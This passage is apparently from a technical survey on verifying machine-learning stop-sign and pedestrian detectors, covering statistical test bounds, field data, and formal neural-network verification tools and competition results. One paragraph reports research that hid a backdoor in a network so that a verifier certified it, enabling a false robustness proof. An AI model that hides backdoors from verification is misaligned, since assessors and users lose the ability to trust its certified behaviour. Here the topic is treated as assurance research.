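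If the detector misses one sign in the 29,956 tests, the verifiers can claim only that its failure rate is below about 1 in 6,300. To claim 1 in 10,000 with one failure, they need about 47,400 tests in total, and they should decide on this number before they start. If they plan for 29,956 tests and extend the run only when they see a failure, the probability of passing a detector whose failure rate is exactly 1 in 10,000 rises from 5 to 7.6 per cent. If the developers repair the model instead, the test count restarts from zero because the weights have changed.

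### Many frames of few signs

The formula assumes independent tests, and video frames are far from independent. A standard correction from survey statistics divides the number of frames N by a factor that depends on the number of frames per sign, m, and the correlation ρ between the results for two frames of the same sign:

effective number = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 1,000 signs, 179 frames of each and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 1 + 178 × 0.5 = 90. The 179,000 frames carry about as much information as 1,990 independent ones. If the detector finds the sign in every frame, a verifier who ignores the correlation would claim a failure rate below 1 in 60,000 per frame, but the data only support a bound of about 1 in 660.

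At this correlation, one sign never counts as more than two independent frames, however many the camera takes, so the verifiers need to visit more signs and a faster camera wouldn't help. They also can't measure the correlation from a test without failures, because every result is the same. The cautious choice is to set ρ to 1 and count signs instead of frames. Signs that the car passed on one wet afternoon in one town are not fully independent either, so the verifiers should spread their recordings over many places and days.

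### Wrong labels and unplanned roads

A test result also needs a margin for errors in the labels and for driving outside the planned conditions. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, calculate this margin for a component that recognises stop signs on public roads in Germany. They require 99.99 per cent confidence that the component misses at most 0.2 per cent of signs. On 100,000 test images of stop signs, it must miss fewer than 149, compared with the average of 200 expected at a miss rate of 0.2 per cent.

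They then suppose that 0.05 per cent of use falls outside the planned conditions, perhaps because the car crosses into France. Nobody has tested the component there, so they assume it always fails. This lowers the failure rate allowed in the test from 0.2 to about 0.15 per cent. Label errors have a larger effect. If 0.1 per cent of the labels are wrong and each wrong label hides a miss, the limit of 149 misses falls to 64, even before allowing for use in France. A monitor that catches some failures while the car is driving can make up for part of these reductions.

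The assumed label error rate of 0.1 per cent equals the upper bound, at 95 per cent confidence, from an audit that finds no errors in 3,000 labels. At 99.99 per cent confidence, the same audit only shows that the rate is below about 0.3 per cent, which is more than the whole allowance for misses. To justify the figure of 0.1 per cent at this higher confidence, the team would have to check about 9,200 labels and find no errors.

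Kläs and colleagues mention correlation between images as a threat but leave it out of their equations. If the 100,000 images in the example were video frames with the correlation used above, they would provide as much evidence as about 1,100 independent images. That is too few for the claim, which needs at least 4,601 even if the component misses nothing.

### Failure rates too low to test

Two papers from 1993 set out the classic argument that testing alone cannot demonstrate very low failure rates. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system with a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing during a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours, so testers would expect to wait 1.14 million years for the first failure if they ran one copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000.

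Butler and Finelli examined whether engineers could reach the target by fixing each bug they find and extrapolating the improvement. They fitted such a trend to six experimental programs and calculated that finding the last bug that kept each program from meeting the target would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains why the extrapolation fails. Engineers tend to find and remove the faults that cause frequent failures first, so the remaining faults rarely cause failures and each repair improves the program less. In one command and control system, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure by the 40th failure, and 70 times by the 130th. The paper also cites data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only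 about once in 5,000 years of running.

They think such strict targets are still meaningful, because a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour implies about a 10 per cent chance of at least one failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. They conclude that combining test results with other evidence raises the level of reliability that engineers can justify, but not far enough. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the levels that anyone can justify scientifically "relatively modest".

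The argument is somewhat weaker for cars, because a car maker may have a million of them on the road, whereas Butler and Finelli assumed that cost would rarely allow more than ten copies on test. If each car drives for an hour a day, the fleet takes 300 days to cover the 300 million hours needed for a limit of 10⁻⁸ failures per hour. But the developers would have to leave the model unchanged throughout, and someone would have to notice every failure. The cars would also pass many of the same signs repeatedly, so the hours would not all be independent.

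### Prior evidence and redundancy

One reply to the classic argument is that nobody should judge a system on test results alone, and Bayesian inference can include other evidence. The assessor starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and updates it with the test results. With a flat prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the assessor needs 29,955 tests without failure to be 95 per cent sure of a rate below 1 in 10,000, almost the same number as in the classic argument. A more favourable prior has the same effect as tests already passed, so with a prior worth 20,000 tests, about 10,000 new ones without failure are enough.

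The figure of 20,000 is hard to justify. A good record with the previous version of the detector is evidence for it only if the new version behaves like the old one, and models that differ only in their random seed can behave quite differently in unusual conditions.

Conservative Bayesian inference asks less of the assessor. Suppose an assessor is 90 per cent sure before testing that the failure rate is at most 1 in 100,000, and isn't willing to say anything more. Many priors fit this statement, and the method uses the one least favourable to the claim. It puts the 90 per cent at exactly 1 in 100,000 and the other 10 per cent just above 1 in 10,000, where an unacceptable detector has the best chance of passing. After n tests without a failure, the assessor's confidence that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000 is

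0.9(1 − 10⁻⁵)ⁿ / [0.9(1 − 10⁻⁵)ⁿ + 0.1(1 − 10⁻⁴)ⁿ].

An assessor who starts out 90 per cent sure reaches 95 per cent after about 8,300 tests, less than a third of the number the simple formula requires. An assessor who starts out only 50 per cent sure needs about 32,700, which is more than the simple formula requires. The saving therefore comes entirely from the initial 90 per cent. That figure would have to be based on evidence about the data and the training procedure, which is hard to put into numbers.

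Engineers can also add a second detector. If two detectors each miss 1 sign in 10,000 and fail independently, both will miss the same sign only once in 100 million. Butler and Finelli object that no experiment can establish independence at failure rates this low. Independence is also implausible for learned detectors, because two networks trained on the same German images will tend to miss the same faded signs.

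*Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes a much simpler calculation for systems whose second channel is so simple that it may contain no faults. The assessor multiplies the probability that the complex channel fails by the probability that the simple one contains any fault. For example, if a detector misses 1 sign in 1,000 and the assessor is 99 per cent sure that a small program for looking up stop signs on a map is faultless, the car misses at most about 1 sign in 100,000. The assessor doesn't have to assume that the two channels fail independently. But the map must also be correct, and it won't show signs put up since it was last updated.

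### Weighting failures by use

Verifiers can also divide the possible inputs into cells, test the cells separately, and weight each result by how often the cell occurs in use. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, develop this into a reliability model for classifiers. It estimates λ, the probability that the classifier gets the next input wrong, in four steps:

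1. Divide the input space into cells so small that every input in a cell should have the same correct label. The smallest distance between two examples with different labels in the data sets the size.
2. Estimate the probability Opᵢ that an input falls in cell i. Together these probabilities form the operational profile, a description of how people will use the system. The researchers fit a smooth density to the examples they have collected.
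3. Estimate the probability λᵢ that the classifier is wrong within cell i, by running it on random inputs from the cell. Labelled examples in the cell supply the correct answer. If there are none, the researchers take the classifier's own most common answer in that cell as correct.
4. Combine the estimates as λ = Σ Opᵢ · λᵢ, and combine their uncertainties to get an upper bound.

Dong and colleagues first tried this on an artificial problem, points in a square divided into 62,500 cells. Their estimate of the error probability was 0.49 per cent, with an upper bound hardly any higher, while the ordinary error on test data was 1.8 per cent. The difference is worrying because, if the test data represent real use, the test error estimates the same quantity directly. They attribute the low figure to a robust classifier. Another likely cause is the rule for cells without labels. If the classifier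 gives the same wrong answer throughout such a cell, the method records no errors there. The results on two other artificial data sets fit this explanation. With sparse data, the estimate was 0.83 per cent against a test error of 8 per cent, and with dense data it was 0.52 per cent against 0.79 per cent. The researchers concede that the rule is a strong assumption where a classifier performs very badly in some regions, and suggest paying people to label more cells.

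Images need a further step, because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of pixels. The researchers train a second network to compress each image into a few numbers and estimate the operational profile in that compressed space. They then test small changes around a random sample of images and average the results, weighted by the profile.

In one case study, a simulated underwater vehicle had to recognise six objects, including a pipe and its docking cage. A second network compressed each camera image from 196,608 numbers to 8. Adversarial training, which adds images altered to mislead the model, lowered the estimated error probability. In another case study, a small wheeled robot looked for five kinds of traffic sign. Adversarial training reduced its average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81, and the reliability estimate suggested that the training could make the detector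 less reliable overall, so a robustness test alone might have favoured the worse model.

Estimating the operational profile is the weakest step, and the researchers list it first among the unsolved difficulties. Compressing images to eight numbers preserves the main features of the objects but blurs the background, which on a road might include a branch in front of a sign. Rare cells are a greater problem because a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 may come entirely from conditions that each occur less than once in 10,000 encounters, and the data will contain hardly any examples of them. For images, the final calculation also treats errors in the estimated profile as negligible. However, data for the profile don't need labels, and car makers have millions of miles of recordings.

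### Field data by driving situation

*CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) divides the operating conditions into situations that people can name, such as "rain, high wind, night", which are easier to count, and keeps a separate record for each. It proposes collecting the data mainly through shadow operation, in which the model runs in cars on the road but does not control them, so its errors are harmless.

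For a situation with r successes and s failures, the estimated success rate is (r + 1)/(r + s + 2), which starts at one half and moves towards the observed rate as data arrive. The uncertainty is 2/(r + s + 2). If the car's estimated probability of rain is 80 per cent, a failure adds 0.8 to the failure count for rain and 0.2 to the failure count for dry weather. An overall estimate weights each situation by how often it occurs.

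In a simulation of 5,000 operating cycles, with eight situations whose failure rates the researchers had set, the estimates moved towards the true rates and stayed less certain for rare situations. They then applied the method to YOLOv12, a recent version of the YOLO detector, using 10,000 labelled images from BDD100K, a public collection of driving scenes. The results for people were:

| Situation | Found | Missed | Estimated recall | Uncertainty |
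|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.005 |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.083 |

The overall recall does not show how the model performs in fog. Herd and colleagues say there is too little data on fog at dawn or dusk, and recommend collecting more or restricting use in those conditions. Their results seem to support a stronger conclusion, that recall in those conditions is below average. If the 22 people are independent cases, a 95 per cent confidence interval for recall runs from about 8 to 45 per cent, entirely below the average. But several of them may have been in the same image, which would make the evidence weaker.

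These results come from images with known answers. In shadow operation, the detector's misses have to be identified in some other way. The car can compare the detector's output with a map, with the driver's braking or with a larger model that runs later on a server, but a sign that all of them miss leaves no record. Errors in recording the driving conditions also matter. When the researchers deliberately assigned some clear-day results to fog at dawn, the estimate for fog rose noticeably because it rested on so few cases.

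Herd and colleagues acknowledge other limits of their method. It gives old results the same weight as new ones, so it reacts slowly if performance drifts. It also treats missing a nearby pedestrian the same as missing a distant one. With dozens of conditions, most combinations would have almost no data, and conditions that nobody has listed have no record.

Field data are still the most practical source of large samples. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive 30 miles a day would meet about 1,500 stop signs a day, so it would take ten days to reach the 14,978 encounters needed for a limit of 1 in 5,000. Because commuters pass the same signs every morning, the verifiers should count distinct signs and conditions, and expect to need more than ten days.

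### When a subgroup overrules the average

Whether a bad result in one group matters depends first on how strict the requirement is. Suppose one encounter in 1,000 happens in fog at dawn and the detector finds only a quarter of the signs there. This adds 0.075 percentage points to the overall miss rate, which is negligible if the limit is 5 per cent. But if the limit is 1 in 5,000, or 0.02 per cent, it is almost four times the limit, even if the detector misses no signs in other conditions.

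A weighted average that is right for the fleet can also be wrong for particular people. Someone who lives in a foggy valley drives in fog far more often than the average driver. The pedestrian detector that Bennaceur and colleagues tested repeatedly missed children, and a good average over all pedestrians would not make that acceptable. If a requirement is meant to hold in every listed condition, as the robustness requirement for the stop-sign detector probably is, one clear failure is enough to reject the model, whatever its average.

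The failure has to be clear, because some combinations of conditions will score low by chance. With 100 independent images for each of the 1,728 combinations, and a true recall of 95 per cent in each, two or three combinations would score 87 per cent or lower. The verifiers should test the worst combinations again on new images before they conclude that the model fails in those conditions.

Failures can also go unnoticed in small groups. It takes at least 59 independent tests without a miss to show a recall of 95 per cent in one combination, and it would take about 26 million signs to show a failure rate below 1 in 5,000 in every combination. Verifiers can therefore support a strict rate only for the whole operational design domain or for a few broad groups, and use the finer combinations to look for gross failures. When they find one, the developers can improve the model, or exclude the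 condition if the car can recognise it in time.

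## Proving properties of the trained network

Formal verification can cover inputs that nobody would think to test, but someone has to describe the set of inputs mathematically, and a program has to finish the proof in a reasonable time. So far, these two requirements have prevented proofs about most of what a stop-sign detector does.

### Inputs, outputs and counterexamples

Let h be the trained model. The verifiers choose a set X of inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs, and ask a tool whether

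h(x) ∈ Y for every x ∈ X.

The tool either proves this, finds a counterexample (an x in X whose output lies outside Y), or runs out of time.

Local robustness fits this form. Take an image x₀ that a classifier correctly labels as a stop sign, with pixel values between 0 and 1. The classifier gives each class a score y and chooses the highest. For a distance ε,

X = {x : |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i}

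Y = {y : y_stop > y_j for every other class j}.

With ε = 2/255, each value may move by up to two brightness levels in either direction. For a colour image of only 30 by 30 pixels, X then contains about 5²⁷⁰⁰ images, a number with nearly 1,900 digits.

The best-known example that doesn't involve images comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Researchers trained 45 small experimental networks to replace its large table of advice. Each network has five inputs: the distance ρ to the other aircraft, its direction θ, its heading ψ relative to one's own, and the two speeds. It produces five scores, one for "clear of conflict" and one each for a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) wrote ten properties for these networks in their paper *Reluplex*. The third one is:

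- X: ρ is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet, θ is between −0.06 and 0.06 radians, ψ is at least 3.10 radians, the aircraft's own speed is at least 980 feet per second, and the other's is at least 960.
- Y: the score for "clear of conflict" is not the lowest.

In other words, if another aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching fast, the system must not report that all is clear. Here X includes every such encounter, recorded or not, whereas for local robustness X includes only images close to one photograph.

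### Why an exact answer can take so long

Most of the networks that these tools handle are built from weighted sums and rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero:

ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

If each ReLU is fixed as either passing on its input or outputting zero, the network reduces to a linear function, which is easy to check. But each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, which gives 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. Most of these can't occur for any input in X, but the tool has to rule them out.

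No known method avoids this search in every case, because a ReLU network can encode logic puzzles. In the puzzle called 3-SAT, the task is to make every clause in a list true, where a clause looks like "p or not q or r". Let the network's inputs be numbers between 0 and 1, with 1 meaning true. Then

ReLU(1 − p − (1 − q) − r) = ReLU(q − p − r)

is 1 if this clause is false and 0 if it is true. Subtracting one such term per clause from 1 gives an output y₁ that reaches 1 only if every clause is true. To rule out fractions such as p = 0.5, a second output y₂ adds up ReLU(p) − ReLU(2p − 1) over all the variables, which gives 0 only if each variable is exactly 0 or 1. A tool that can decide whether any input gives y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0 has solved the puzzle.

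Finding a counterexample is therefore at least as hard as 3-SAT. A proposed counterexample is also quick to check, which makes the problem NP-complete, as Katz and colleagues proved. Nobody has found a method that solves such problems in polynomial time even in the worst cases, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

Particular cases can still be easy. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a benchmark of 100 such puzzles, written as ReLU networks, with up to 100 variables and 500 clauses. Four tools solved all of them within the limit of about 100 seconds per puzzle.

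### Exact search with a constraint solver

Reluplex extends the simplex method, the standard algorithm for linear programming. It looks for a counterexample as follows:

1. Give each ReLU two separate variables, z for its input and r for its output, and ignore the connection between them for now.
2. Use the simplex method to find values that satisfy all the linear constraints, including that x lies in X and the output lies outside Y. If there are none, there is no counterexample.
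3. Look for a ReLU whose values violate r = max(0, z). If all of them are consistent, the values are a genuine counterexample.
4. Otherwise change z or r to repair that ReLU, then repair any linear constraints that the change has broken.
5. If the same ReLU keeps breaking, split the problem into two cases, one with z ≥ 0 and r = z, the other with z ≤ 0 and r = 0, and solve each separately.

The method splits into cases only when repairs fail, so it often settles a question after checking a tiny share of the combinations. Its successor Marabou (2019) also accepts other piecewise-linear functions, tightens the bounds on each variable before searching, and divides the cases among several processors. Both can be very slow on networks with many thousands of ReLUs, since each step involves the whole system of constraints.

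### Bounds, with an example by hand

Bound propagation is faster than exact methods but less precise. The tool calculates limits on each layer's values from the limits on the layer before, rather than searching for an input that violates the property. If the limits on the output lie inside Y, the property holds.

Consider a network with two inputs, a and b, both between 0 and 1:

y = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a).

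The aim is to prove that y is at most 1. The simplest method, interval arithmetic, computes a range for each value. Both a − b and b − a lie between −1 and 1, so each ReLU lies between 0 and 1, and y lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the claim. For y to reach 2, the first ReLU would need a = 1 and b = 0 while the second would need a = 0 and b = 1, which is impossible. Interval arithmetic doesn't rule this case out because it bounds each ReLU separately, ignoring that both depend on the same inputs.

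Splitting the inputs into two cases proves the claim. If a ≥ b, the second ReLU is 0 and y = a − b, which is at most 1. If a < b, the first ReLU is 0 and y = b − a, which is also at most 1. These two cases cover all inputs.

A better kind of bound proves the claim without splitting. If z lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line (z + 1)/2. Keeping this line as a formula in a and b, instead of reducing it to an interval at once, gives

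y ≤ (a − b + 1)/2 + (b − a + 1)/2 = 1.

The inputs cancel because they remain in the formula as variables. Lower bounds work similarly. ReLU(z) is at least αz for any slope α between 0 and 1, and the slope can differ for each ReLU, so y ≥ (α₁ − α₂)(a − b). Slopes of 1 and 0 give only y ≥ −1, but equal slopes give y ≥ 0. A tool can start with any slopes in this range and adjust them with gradient steps like those used in training.

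Linear bounds can also be too loose. Add a third input c, again between 0 and 1, and let

y = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − c) + ReLU(c − a).

Whatever the order of the three inputs, y equals the largest minus the smallest, so it can't exceed 1. Interval bounds prove only that y is at most 3, and straight-line bounds prove that it is at most 1.5. To prove the limit of 1, the tool has to split the problem into cases.

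### Branch and bound

Branch and bound combines the two ideas. The tool calculates bounds, and wherever they are too loose, it splits the problem and calculates them again. It can split on the sign of a ReLU's input or cut the set X into smaller boxes. In the example with three inputs, suppose the tool first splits on whether a ≥ b and then on whether b ≥ c. If both are true, the first two ReLUs add up to a − c and the straight line for the third is (c − a + 1)/2, so y ≤ (a − c + 1)/2, which is at most 1. This case needs no third split, and neither does the case where both are false. The other two cases need one more split each, so there are six cases in total instead of eight. On a large network, finishing a case early can avoid millions of others.

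The leading tool, α,β-CROWN, works this way and runs many cases in parallel on a graphics processor. The α refers to the adjustable slopes, and the β refers to multipliers that bring the split conditions into the bounds. For example, suppose the input to a ReLU is b − a, which can be as large as 1 in general. In a case where a ≥ b, the tool can add β(a − b) to an upper bound for any β ≥ 0, because the added term can't be negative there. Adding it to b − a with β = 1 gives 0, so b − a is at most 0 and the ReLU is off. The tool sets these multipliers by gradient steps too, which is much faster than solving a linear program for every case.

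Most tools first try to find a counterexample with a quick search, since one bad input settles the question and makes the bounds unnecessary.

### ACAS Xu and the 2026 competition

Results on the ACAS Xu networks show how much verification methods have improved. Ladner and colleagues recall that the original verification times ranged from seconds to days, and that some runs never finished. The 2026 competition used the same ten properties, testing four on all 45 networks and six on one network each. Three tools resolved all 186 cases within the limit of 116 seconds per case, proving the property in 139 and finding counterexamples in the other 47. PyRAT, one of the three, needed less than three seconds for each of the first 45 cases. However, these networks are small, with only 13,000 parameters and five inputs each.

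The competition has run every year since 2020. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranked seven tools, and the 2026 edition ranked thirteen. α,β-CROWN won both. The table gives its 2026 results on some of the benchmarks.

| Networks | Parameters | Average time limit | Proved | Refuted | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
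| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 6 minutes | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| German traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 8 minutes | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Small photographs, 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG16, large photographs | 138 million | 20 minutes | 18 | 0 | 0 |

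Over the whole main track, α,β-CROWN answered 3,164 of 3,373 questions, or 94 per cent. This figure is a poor predictor of how it would do on a new network. Nearly a third of the questions come from one benchmark whose networks have about 4,000 parameters, and without it the share drops to 91 per cent. Other choices of question lower the share, because the people who proposed the two photograph and transformer benchmarks with a 100-second limit left out images for which a simple method could already prove the property.

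α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of the competition's properties for VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. If size means the number of parameters, this is a counterexample to the 2025 claim by Paterson and colleagues that formal methods do not scale to the size of the networks in many industrial applications. But the tool neither proved nor disproved 77 of the 200 properties for the small transformers, which have less than a thousandth as many parameters. The types of layer and the size of X matter. Some of the VGG16 properties allowed only a single pixel to change, although others allowed changes to all 150,528 input values.

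Seven tools answered all 62 questions about the networks from Collins Aerospace that predict the remaining life of aircraft parts. Some questions are about robustness, and others are about whether the prediction moves in the right direction when an input changes or stays in an expected range. Paterson and colleagues' pessimism therefore seems out of date for small networks that take sensor readings as inputs.

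It still holds for the stop-sign detector. The competition's detection benchmark uses a cut-down version of YOLO that takes images of 52 by 52 pixels. If a high-definition frame were shrunk to that width, a stop sign at 80 metres would be less than half a pixel wide. The property requires only that at least one box still reports the same object with enough confidence. It does not constrain the box's position or rule out false reports. Even so, α,β-CROWN left 6 of the 72 questions unresolved.

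The traffic-sign result reflects worse on the networks than on the tools. These networks store their weights almost entirely as +1 or −1 to save memory, and the most accurate of them correctly classifies 96 per cent of the German test images. The tools were given 45 cases, made up of nine images with five limits each on the change in pixel values. α,β-CROWN found a counterexample in 36 of them, and no tool proved the property in any. Counterexamples also seem easier to find than proofs on large inputs. The largest input in the competition has 1.2 million values, and four tools refuted all six properties of that network. Ashmore and colleagues treat a failed proof like a failed test, as a reason to return to the data or the training, and for now this may be the most practical use of these tools on image networks.

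### Fog strength instead of pixel distance

Real changes to a road scene don't stay within two brightness levels per pixel. Fog changes nearly every pixel by a large amount, but in a regular way. A simple model mixes the original image x₀ with the colour of the fog, g:

x(s) = (1 − s)·x₀ + s·g, with 0 ≤ s ≤ S.

At a strength of s = 0.5, white fog turns a black pixel mid-grey. A set based on pixel distance would need ε = 0.5 to include the fogged image. But with ε = 0.5, X also contains a plain grey image, whatever x₀ shows. The sets around a stop sign and a speed-limit sign then both contain this grey image. A classifier can't give it both labels, so no classifier can be proved robust at this distance for both signs.

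DeepCert, a method that Paterson and colleagues recommend for the stop-sign detector, uses fog strength as the distance. It puts a mathematical model of the fog in front of the network and verifies the two together. With the formula above, the only input is s, so X is a line of images instead of a box with thousands of dimensions. The tool can then search for the greatest strength S up to which the network never misclassifies the sign. This is easier to compute and closer to what a safety engineer wants to know.

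The result applies to real fog only to the extent that the formula models it accurately. The formula fades everything equally, whereas real fog hides distant objects more than near ones. Some conditions can't be written as formulas over pixels. Paterson and colleagues plan a separate proof of the detector's robustness to small input changes, because correct classification doesn't guarantee a correct bounding box.

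A realistic description doesn't guarantee that X is large, either. One competition benchmark covers small movements of an indoor robot's camera, such as a rotation of 0.00025 degrees or a shift of 10 micrometres, which a car at 30 mph travels in less than a millionth of a second.

### Images that nobody tested

DeepCert's guarantee covers only the images in the verification set. If a tool proves that the network recognises 3,000 photographed signs at every fog strength up to 0.5, the proof does not cover the next sign on the road, because a photograph of that sign differs from each of the 3,000 by far more than fog would change them.

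Extending the result from those 3,000 signs to others requires random sampling, as in ordinary testing. If a tool proves for each of 29,956 randomly drawn signs that the network recognises it at every fog strength up to S, the verifiers can say with 95 per cent confidence that the network would fail somewhere in that range for fewer than 1 sign in 10,000. An ordinary test would need just as many signs to support this bound, and only for the fog present in each photograph. At five minutes per proof, the proofs would take 104 days on one machine.

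Another approach derives X from the network's own behaviour. In *Are we ready for the first EASA guidance*, Brat describes Prophecy, a NASA tool that infers likely contracts of the form "if the input satisfies σ, the output satisfies P" and then tries to prove them. The sets it finds need not be boxes of a fixed size around test images. But an inferred contract describes what the network does, which may be wrong, so somebody still has to compare it with the requirement. That is difficult if σ doesn't correspond to anything a person would recognise on a road.

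### From a proof to a safety claim

In the AMLAS argument pattern, a formal proof counts as evidence only if the safety case also justifies that the property captures the intent of the safety requirement and that the mathematical model adequately represents the trained model and its environment. The pattern has no separate claim that the proving program is correct, although the result depends on it.

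Even the ACAS Xu property covers only part of the safety requirement. It forbids the answer "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is approaching head-on, but a network that always advised turning towards the other aircraft would satisfy it. The full requirement is that the aircraft don't collide. That depends on how both aircraft move after the advice, so it needs a proof about the whole system.

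The mismatch is larger for the stop-sign detector, because its performance requirement is a mean average precision of at least 0.90, which is a statistic over a data set and can't be checked one input at a time. Recall is easier to connect to proofs. Suppose a tool proves, for 2,850 of 3,000 images, that the detector finds the sign at every fog strength up to S, using the car's own confidence threshold. Recall on the 3,000 images is then at least 95 per cent throughout that range, even if the fog strength differs from image to image. False reports and position errors need separate properties.

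The proof must also hold for the quantised network in the car. A proof about the original network can carry over if it establishes a large enough margin between scores. Suppose the verifiers can show that quantisation changes no score by more than δ for any input in X. If the tool has proved that the original network's score for "stop sign" exceeds every other score by more than 2δ on X, the quantised network also answers "stop sign", because that score can drop by at most δ while another rises by at most δ. Verifying the quantised network directly is simpler, if the tools can handle it.

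The proof often doesn't cover other parts of the component. The property in the competition's YOLO benchmark concerns the network's raw output. In a car, ordinary software resizes the camera image before it reaches the network, and afterwards discards weak and duplicate boxes. An error in that software could cause the component to miss the stop sign even if the proof about the network is correct.

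### Provers that make mistakes

A prover is sound if a property holds whenever the prover reports a proof of it. Many algorithms are sound when they calculate with exact real numbers, but computers round. If a tool's true upper bound is 1.00000001 and it rounds this down to 1, it may report a proof of a false claim. The deployed network also rounds, possibly in a different order, so it may not behave exactly like the function in the proof.

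Jia and Rinard demonstrated these errors in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2021) by finding misclassified images inside regions that a verifier had certified as robust. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Zombori and colleagues constructed networks whose mixture of very large and very small numbers hid a backdoor from a verifier. A dishonest supplier could therefore deliver a network with a false proof that the customer's own verifier would confirm.

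Eight of the thirteen tools in the 2026 competition had at least one answer marked wrong, even though a wrong answer loses 150 points and a right one earns only 10. Missing counterexamples also count as wrong answers, so the totals don't show how many proofs were false. Most of the 955 errors by a new tool called Agate seem to come from a bug in how it wrote out its counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94 errors and nnenum had 58. α,β-CROWN had one, on a benchmark that its own team had designed to catch unsound tools by planting counterexamples that the usual searches miss.

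Rounding makes it hard to judge the answers. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the stated limits by a small amount, so one tool could prove a property while another refuted it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026 the input must satisfy the limits exactly. If the output misses by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the organisers don't count the result against a tool that claimed a proof.

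A clean record in the competition isn't good evidence of soundness either. The organisers generally don't know the right answers in advance, so they accept a claimed proof unless some tool produces a valid counterexample. SobolBox, for instance, mostly samples the network and reports that a property holds if the samples suggest that it does. Its developer calls such results "high-confidence but unsound", yet the competition counted 115 of them as proofs for ACAS Xu.

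On the small transformers, a tool called ACT claimed to have proved all 200 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 123 and the others fewer. The competition's results can't establish whether ACT's 77 additional proofs are valid. ACT may have a better method for these networks, but it gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks. The team that proposed the transformer benchmark had also removed the images with known counterexamples, so the benchmark would hardly ever expose a false proof.

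### Certificates and checked provers

One way to handle rounding errors is to round every upper bound up and every lower bound down, so that the errors can only make a proof fail. PyRAT's developers claim that it is sound under floating-point arithmetic when it runs on a CPU. In 2026 they entered it on a machine with a GPU, so the claim may not cover all of its results there.

A more general remedy is for the tool to write out its proof so that a much simpler program can check it. For ReLU networks, this proof certificate can consist of the list of splits and, for each final case, a set of multipliers. In the example with two inputs, take the case a ≥ b, where y = a − b, and suppose that y could exceed 1. Three inequalities would then hold together:

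a ≤ 1, −b ≤ 0, −(a − b) < −1.

Multiplying each by 1 and adding them gives 0 < 0, which is impossible. The certificate for this case is the three multipliers 1, 1, 1. Finding suitable multipliers may take a long search, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition, which a program can do with exact fractions. The checker also has to confirm that the splits cover all of X, which is easy if each split divides a case into z ≥ 0 and z ≤ 0.

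Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) added certificates of this kind to Marabou. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2023) then began writing a checker in Imandra, a system for proving programs correct, so that the checker itself could be proved correct. Reviewers would then have to trust a short program instead of a large and constantly changing one. This matters more as tools become quicker to write. Two researchers used an AI coding assistant to build Vibecheck in two months, and it came second in the 2026 competition with no recorded wrong answers. Few safety assessors would trust a tool built that way if they couldn't check its results, but a valid certificate would be equally good evidence regardless of who or what wrote the tool.

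A certificate for a proof with millions of cases contains millions of sets of multipliers to store and check. Methods that run on graphics processors also produce bounds with rounding errors, which someone has to correct before an exact checker will accept them. The competition doesn't yet require certificates for claimed proofs, though Ladner and colleagues name this as a longer-term goal. Until then, an assessor can ask for proofs of the same property from two tools that don't share code. SuperSimple and α,β-CROWN, for example, would be an unsuitable pair because both calculate their bounds with the same library.

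## Specifying perception in symbols and checking the whole control loop

The most important requirement on the stop-sign detector is that it reports a sign whenever the image contains one. Proving this requires a definition of the set X of all images that contain a stop sign, and nobody can write that set as a formula over pixel values. The set of images that contain a pedestrian is just as hard to define. A formula that looked for a red region with eight sides would need the same endless list of exceptions as a written low-level requirement. A program that could decide exactly which images contain a stop sign would itself be a perfect detector, so the developers would no longer need the network.

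Local robustness avoids this problem because a person labels one photograph and the formula describes only small changes to it. Researchers have tried two ways to specify more than this. One is to write rules about concepts such as "red" or "octagonal" and use another network to score how strongly an image shows them. The other is to specify what the whole vehicle must do and derive the network's requirements from that.

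### Rules about concepts

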